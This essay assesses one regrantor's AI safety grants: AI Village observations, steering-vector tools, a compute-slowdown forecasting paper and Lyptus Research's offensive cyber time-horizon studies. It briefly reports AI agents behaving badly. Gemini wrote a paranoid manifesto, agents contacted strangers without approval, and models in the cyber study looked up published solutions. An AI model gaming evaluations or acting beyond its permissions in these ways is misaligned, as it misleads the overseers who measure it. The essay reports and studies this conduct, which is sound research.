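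The Village's sample of each model is still tiny. By late August 2026 the main Village had 27 agents, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, but each was a different model, so nobody can tell whether an odd behaviour comes from the model or from something that happened to that copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, had run for more than 1,427 hours by July 2026, and earlier that year it had written a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an enemy working through its computer, as AI Village's *Saving Gemini* recounts. A fresh copy might never do this. Sage has tried giving some of the goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole group, but it has run only a few of these trials.

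In June 2026 Sage released more than a year of the agents' records, and it later offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to study them. Outside viewers have written about the models' personalities, as Jenner had hoped, for instance in AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. Sage now requires agents to get approval before contacting strangers.

All this makes the Village a better source of observations, but it still isn't a controlled experiment. Tekofsky compares it to anthropology. If Becker wanted a place to discover behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, the Village provides one, but it still can't provide reliable estimates of how often models behave that way.

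Becker's share of the credit is hard to work out. Sage raised the Village's running time to four hours a day in October 2025, citing increased funding, but Kokotajlo alone had given more than Becker. By June 2026 the Village cost about $10,000 a month in computing and infrastructure, so Becker's $71,700 would have covered about seven months of those costs.

### Theia Vogel

In November 2025, Becker gave $17,500 to Theia Vogel, an independent researcher also known as thebes, who experiments with language models and publishes free tools for studying them. Charles Foster, a colleague of Becker's, had recommended Vogel, and Becker asked Vogel to post a proposal. Vogel replied that funding would not have seemed like an option otherwise. In 2023, Becker had hoped to make grants like this one, to people who hadn't realised they could ask for funding.

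Vogel's best-known tool, repeng, makes steering vectors. To build one, a researcher runs a model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and records the activity inside the network. The steering vector is a list of numbers representing the typical difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt. Adding it to the network's activity while the model writes makes the text more cheerful, and subtracting it makes the text gloomier. The researcher can do this without retraining the model, and can learn something about how the model represents cheerfulness.

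Vogel wanted to work next on model diff amplification, a method for finding out what a round of training has changed. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The method compares the scores before and after training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose training raises the score of a harmful reply from 2.0 to 2.3. With α set to 10, the amplified score is 5.3, so the reply becomes much more likely to appear. Researchers can then find a rare side effect of training in a few samples instead of thousands.

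In the Manifund proposal, Vogel offered a tutorial and basic tools for $5,000. For $10,000, Vogel would also try to make the method work with vLLM, a widely used program for running models quickly, and for $20,000 or more, would try to do the same for steering vectors. Further money would pay for open-ended research and writing. Vogel had already completed a $5,000 grant to add steering vectors to llama.cpp, another popular program.

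Becker cared more about the writing than the tools. He hoped that small grants would let skilled experimenters who are sceptical of AI risk take time away from their jobs to do research and blog about it. People in AI safety and their critics would then read the same posts, and both groups would form more accurate beliefs. Vogel had already attracted readers, with 145,000 clicks on a post about why the seahorse emoji makes models behave strangely and 65,000 on an introduction to steering vectors. But Becker, who called the grant a bet, gave no evidence that such posts change anyone's mind about AI risk, and the grant included no way to find out.

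Other donors brought the total to $26,402, enough for everything on Vogel's price list. Manifund's *Theia Vogel* shows the whole amount still in Vogel's account about three months after Becker's payments. Vogel may have started work before withdrawing the money, but it hadn't yet replaced any wages.

### Parker Whitfill

Parker Whitfill was a doctoral student in economics at MIT who studied how to measure and forecast AI progress. Becker suggested giving him $38,000 so he could pay his way out of teaching and spend the time on research. Whitfill posted the proposal in November 2025, and Manifund's index lists the grant in January 2026.

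Becker began with the grant's drawback, its high cost per hour. He estimated that it cost about $200 for each hour it freed, which would mean about 190 hours in total. He thought this was defensible compared with the full cost of employing technical staff, but admitted that it left much less room for the grant to be worthwhile. By comparison, he had paid $60 an hour for Robert Long's time in 2023.

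He also declared a large conflict of interest. Whitfill was a close collaborator and might continue working with Becker's group at METR, so Becker could benefit professionally, though not financially. Whitfill doesn't seem to have been a METR employee. In May 2026, METR's page about him still listed his affiliation as MIT and described him as a doctoral student.

In support of the grant, Becker argued that very few academic economists work on the most important questions about AI, and that there are few chances to buy more of their time. He thought Whitfill was especially good at getting rough but informative answers quickly, where many academics would spend too long polishing. Becker admitted that this was hard to prove in public because he was relying on his experience of working with Whitfill. As with Long, the relationship that created the conflict of interest was also Becker's main source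 of evidence.

Whitfill later changed the purpose of the grant. He wrote on Manifund that he would probably leave his doctorate soon and the money would go to general career support, such as a salary afterwards, or to experiments and computing. This fits one of Becker's stated reasons, which was to give Whitfill more freedom rather than to support the doctorate. But Becker had also said he trusted Whitfill to return any money not used for its intended purpose, and the new purpose is so broad that almost any use would qualify. His estimate of $200 an hour no longer applies. Whitfill also had $30,000 for research expenses from two other funders.

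#### The paper on compute slowdowns

As an example of Whitfill's approach, Becker offered one of their joint papers, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which examines what happens to AI progress if companies slow the growth of their computing power. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Computing power had grown steadily over the same period, so a simple extrapolation assumes that this growth will continue.

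Their model begins with a formula for the time horizon, Y:

Y = F(A × C)

C is the computing power used to train a model, and A measures how efficiently the training methods use it. F is a function that turns the two into a time horizon. Better methods come from experiments, which also need computing power, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast methods improve. λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Because of β, methods can keep improving at a steady percentage rate only if experimental computing keeps growing. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

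If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at rate γ(1 + λ/β)g, where γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

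The researchers then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. On the old trend, a model would reach a 50% chance of completing a month-long software task in 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. For an 80% chance of success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

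They checked the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models share similar training methods but differ in size. In both families, the time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation after they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks. But the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

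The paper's biggest limitation is its assumption that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better methods. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. When the researchers added human labour to the model, halving the growth of computing power still reduced progress by about 45%. But human staff numbers grow far more slowly than a workforce of AI researchers could, so this result doesn't settle whether computing power is the bottleneck. The paper is therefore most useful to readers who already believe it is.

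Whitfill worked out the theory and did most of the data analysis and writing, which supports Becker's description of him as the project's leader. Becker called the paper "kind of scrappy" but thought it was helping people such as Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, think more clearly about when advanced AI might arrive. The paper came out in November 2025, before the grant was paid, and was one reason Becker made the grant.

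Much the same is true of a study that METR published in March 2026, by Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Becker and Nate Rush. In SWE-bench, a popular test of programming ability, models try to fix real software problems and automated tests check their code. The researchers examined whether the software's maintainers would accept code that passed. According to Kapoor and colleagues' summary, maintainers would reject many of the solutions, so a high SWE-bench score can overstate how useful a model is to working programmers. Whitfill had already organised the collection of the maintainers' judgements when Becker recommended the grant, and Becker gave this as his main example of how quickly Whitfill gets things done.

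## September 2025 to April 2026: from a career change to Lyptus Research

Nearly two-thirds of Becker's second budget went to Sean Peters, an Australian software engineer who had taught himself to run AI evaluations. Becker paid for Peters's career change, then for a study of how well AI systems can hack, and finally for the early months of Lyptus Research, the group Peters founded in Sydney. He knew of Peters through METR because Peters had applied METR's time horizon method to a new subject.

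### The study Peters paid for himself

That subject was offensive cybersecurity, which means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. Criminals and spies do this, as do professionals hired to test companies' defences. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, tested nine models on 552 tasks. These ranged in difficulty from terminal commands that an expert types in seconds to challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The best models had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering. The horizon had doubled roughly every five months since 2019.

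The weakest part was the data on how long the tasks take people. Peters is not a security expert, and he relied heavily on an AI model to estimate times for the harder tasks. Only one set of 40 tasks had recorded times, and these were for the first team to solve each task in a competition. If a typical professional needs an hour for a task that the first team solved in ten minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for only ten minutes' work. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

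Each model also had only one try at each task, because Peters was paying for the runs himself. He found some models searching the web for published solutions, so he restricted their access. He listed the study's weaknesses and called it a rough note, written mainly so that he could learn.

### The first two grants

Becker asked Peters to apply for funding and gave him the full $32,000 in September 2025. Most of it paid for Peters to work four days a week for three months. In a comment on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Becker called the case "extremely straightforward". Of all the independent people building directly on METR's work, Peters had most excited Becker's colleagues. Becker believed that Peters was spending only about a day and a half a week on this research because he lacked money. He also liked Peters's contacts among professional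 security testers, but said he made the grant mainly because of his colleagues' rare enthusiasm.

In 2023 Becker's professional network had helped him less than he expected. Now he worked beside people who knew this subject well and had already noticed Peters. It's less clear that the career change depended on Becker's money. Peters had also applied to a British alignment fund and was applying to Open Philanthropy, and he promised not to accept funding twice for the same work. Either might have funded him later, so the safest claim is that Becker's grant got him money sooner.

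Around the end of 2025, Peters asked for more funding and gave three options: about $11,300 to continue until the end of January, $26,700 until the end of February, or $41,000 until the end of March. Becker paid the largest amount. He commented on Manifund that he was giving "on identical thesis to previous grant" and wished he had given more the first time.

The second grant helped pay Jack Payne, a recent graduate, to lead a better version of the cyber study. It also covered work on control evaluations, which Peters later shelved. Becker said he hadn't thought about the cost of a research engineer and considered the money a bet on Peters. But Payne built the testing software, managed the human experts and became the study's first author, so much of what the grant produced came from someone Becker had not assessed.

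Becker also gave some technical advice. Peters was teaching himself complicated statistical methods, and Becker pointed out that METR deliberately keeps its statistics simple. Simple methods are easier to explain and give researchers fewer chances to make mistakes.

### The 2026 study

Peters had said in November 2025 that he wanted horizons to be easy for officials to understand. Someone who hears that a model can complete an attack that takes a human six minutes half the time can ask what would happen if that became an hour or a day. He and Payne planned to add tasks based on flaws in real software, test more models and run each task several times. They also planned to pay a security expert to estimate how long the tasks take humans, and ended up using ten.

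Lyptus published the result, *Offensive Cyber Time Horizons*, in April 2026. Clark (2026) lists the study's seven task sets in *Import AI 452*. Two cover terminal commands, three come from capture-the-flag competitions, and two use real vulnerabilities. The 15 models range from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both 2026).

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five sets | 291, from seven sets |
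| Human times | Mostly estimates made with AI help, plus winning times from competitions | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
| Models | 9 | 15 |
| Longest 50% horizon | About 6 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| Doubling time since 2019 | About 5 months | 9.8 months |
| Doubling time since 2024 | Not given | 5.7 months |

Lyptus recruited the professionals with a notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offering paid work on tasks matched to their skills. It spent about $10,000 on them, or $1,000 each. That was too little to time them on most of the 291 tasks, many of which take hours, so the study still depends partly on estimates. The professionals checked those estimates against real attempts.

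The rise from six minutes to 3.2 hours is mostly due to a change in measurement. If horizons double every 5.7 months, a 3.2-hour horizon in February 2026 implies a little over an hour for the best models of June 2025, but Peters had found six minutes for that generation. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the likely reason. In 2025 Peters estimated that tasks in one set from a beginners' competition would take an expert between ten seconds and ten minutes. In the new version, tasks from that set take between about five and 41 minutes.

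The two versions also differ on the long-run trend. Extending the old trend back to 2019 implies that GPT-2 had a horizon of well under a second. The new study estimates about 30 seconds, and this higher starting point means slower growth, with a doubling time since 2019 nearly twice as long. The new study's 5.7-month figure doesn't confirm the old five-month one, because the two cover different periods.

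Results also depend heavily on how much text a model may read and write, which researchers count in tokens, or pieces of words. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 3.1-hour horizon with two million tokens per task and a 10.5-hour horizon with ten million. Lyptus concluded that it was probably still underestimating progress. The longer figure is uncertain. According to the unsigned summary, the longest task takes a person about 6.8 hours, so a 10.5-hour horizon extrapolates beyond anything the study tested. The researchers also reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so some of the improvement may have come from getting a second try.

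The best evidence that the broad trend is right comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that horizons on its own cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. These horizons are for an 80% chance of success, so their lengths aren't comparable, but the growth is similarly fast. AISI timed people on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the others.

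Lyptus also found that GLM-5, the best open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. AISI examined a later version, GLM-5.2, and put the gap at four to seven months.

Both studies use self-contained tasks, each with a clear test of success and nobody trying to catch the intruder, so neither measures a whole attack on a defended organisation. Peters thought this could make current models look more dangerous than they are.

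### The bridge grant

By April 2026 Lyptus Research had run out of money. It asked for $100,000 to keep three people working for two months while it registered as an Australian charity and planned larger projects. The budget included $50,000 for staff and $20,000 in back pay for Peters. The third member, Slava Chalnev, was starting separate work on interpretability. Lyptus argued that Australia has plenty of capable people who want to work on AI safety but too few organisations to employ them.

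Becker recommended the full amount. He said his original comment on Peters still held up well, and he could now judge a finished study, which he had discussed with METR colleagues, especially Nate Rush. He thought the work was competent and careful about details, with reasonable human times and no exaggerated claims, and that it compared well with AISI's similar work.

His main worry was that the newest models would saturate the tasks, meaning that they would pass nearly all of them and the tasks could no longer be used to compare models or measure how far a model's ability extends. Peters agreed that this would happen with larger token budgets. AISI was having the same trouble. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Without a token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

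Becker very strongly wanted Lyptus to use more AI labour in its research and to create much harder cybersecurity tasks. After talking to Rush again, he became less sure that the tasks needed to be about cybersecurity. He still thought very hard tasks were extremely valuable, but let Lyptus choose their subject.

#### Asking for too little

Becker also complained that Peters kept asking for too little. Peters wanted to finish proofs of concept and define his projects clearly before requesting large sums, but Becker didn't need that much certainty. He thought the field was in "a state of extreme triage" and didn't want Lyptus to spend its time fundraising, or to spend his own time on repeated small rounds. He told Peters to raise the limit by at least $20,000, and probably by much more. He wasn't yet comfortable with $500,000 but thought they should start the conversation at that figure.

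Peters's figures support the complaint. He estimated that the cyber study cost about $70,000, although his listed items add up to $75,000: $50,000 for salaries, $10,000 for using models, $10,000 for the experts and $5,000 for other costs. His earlier move into the field cost another $20,000. Becker's first two grants came to $73,000, which left Peters about $20,000 short. Peters covered the gap himself until the bridge grant repaid him, and Becker thought it was a shame that he'd had to.

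One advantage of small requests is that the funder can stop at each new round. Lyptus had not chosen its next project when it asked for the bridge grant, and said it wanted to plan larger applications carefully instead of rushing them. A larger grant at that point would have saved time, but Becker would have known less about the work he was funding.

Peters replied within days with two six-month plans:

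| | $300,000 plan | $600,000 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and control salaries | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Use of AI models | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Hired security experts | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Interpretability | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Back pay, overheads and reserve | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Sum of the items | $300,000 | $560,000 |

Peters didn't explain the missing $40,000 in the larger plan. Most of the extra money was for red teaming, in which a business lets hired attackers try to break into its systems. Lyptus would have AI agents and human professionals attack the same businesses and compare how far each got. Two professionals cost about $30,000 a week, so Peters hoped the businesses would share the cost. With the larger budget he could hire a senior cyber researcher and run two or three of these tests, but with the smaller one he would probably choose cheaper studies.

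The plan partly meets Becker's request for harder tasks, because a real company with people defending it is much harder to attack than a competition puzzle. Peters also admitted that Lyptus lacked the expertise to build difficult cyber tasks itself. Red teaming would let it use other people's expertise, though he had only begun discussing the idea with people in the industry.

Becker then gave another $50,000, all he had left, and told other funders about Lyptus. Austin Chen had already approved the project and praised it as the kind of fast, expert-led grant that regranting does best.

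### Was this too much for one recipient?

The bridge grant alone was 43% of Becker's second round, and no other regrantor contributed to any of Peters's three projects. By contrast, Forethought, the research group that received the most money of any project in the 2025 cycle, got $365,000 from five regrantors, according to Manifund. All five could still have been wrong, but each had to decide separately that Forethought was worth funding.

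Becker consulted others about Peters, but the people he named worked at METR. They had reason to like research that used METR's method, and METR gains influence when others adopt it. If they overrated Peters for this reason, Becker repeated the mistake each time he made a grant based on the same thesis. He was open about the link to METR but didn't discuss it as a conflict of interest, although he had discussed one in Whitfill's case. An outside security expert could have told him whether the tasks resembled real attacks, which METR's staff were less qualified to judge.

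AISI's work weakens this objection. AISI, a government institute with its own security specialists, had also chosen to measure cyber ability with time horizons, so the method appeals to people outside METR. Becker also gave the largest sum last, which is a sensible way to back someone with little record in research. Peters had received $73,000 before he and Payne finished their study, and he received about $150,000 once METR's staff could examine it.

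But the study was evidence only about the cyber work, and the bridge grant also supported Chalnev's interpretability research. Becker didn't assess that research in his comments, and METR's enthusiasm for Peters is weak evidence about it. Becker was relying on Peters's hiring judgement for this part of the grant.

The concentration was also risky for Lyptus. Its budget was about $40,000 a month, excluding the back pay. At that rate Becker's money would last a little over three months, and he had no more to give.

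### After April 2026

The study quickly drew readers outside METR. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it in April to argue that each generation of models gets better at harmful tasks along with useful ones. In May, Jeremy Miller, who had spent more than a decade at the training company Offensive Security, presented the work at the NorthSec security conference. Miller (2026), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, the notice for that talk, describes the work as joint research with Peters and Payne. Miller also proposed measuring horizons for defensive work to find out whether AI is helping attackers more than defenders.

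AISI's results were the closest to Lyptus's, but AISI compared its trend with METR's software figures and didn't mention the Lyptus study. In mid-November the Manifund page for the bridge grant still showed no donor after Becker, although a larger funder could have paid Lyptus directly.
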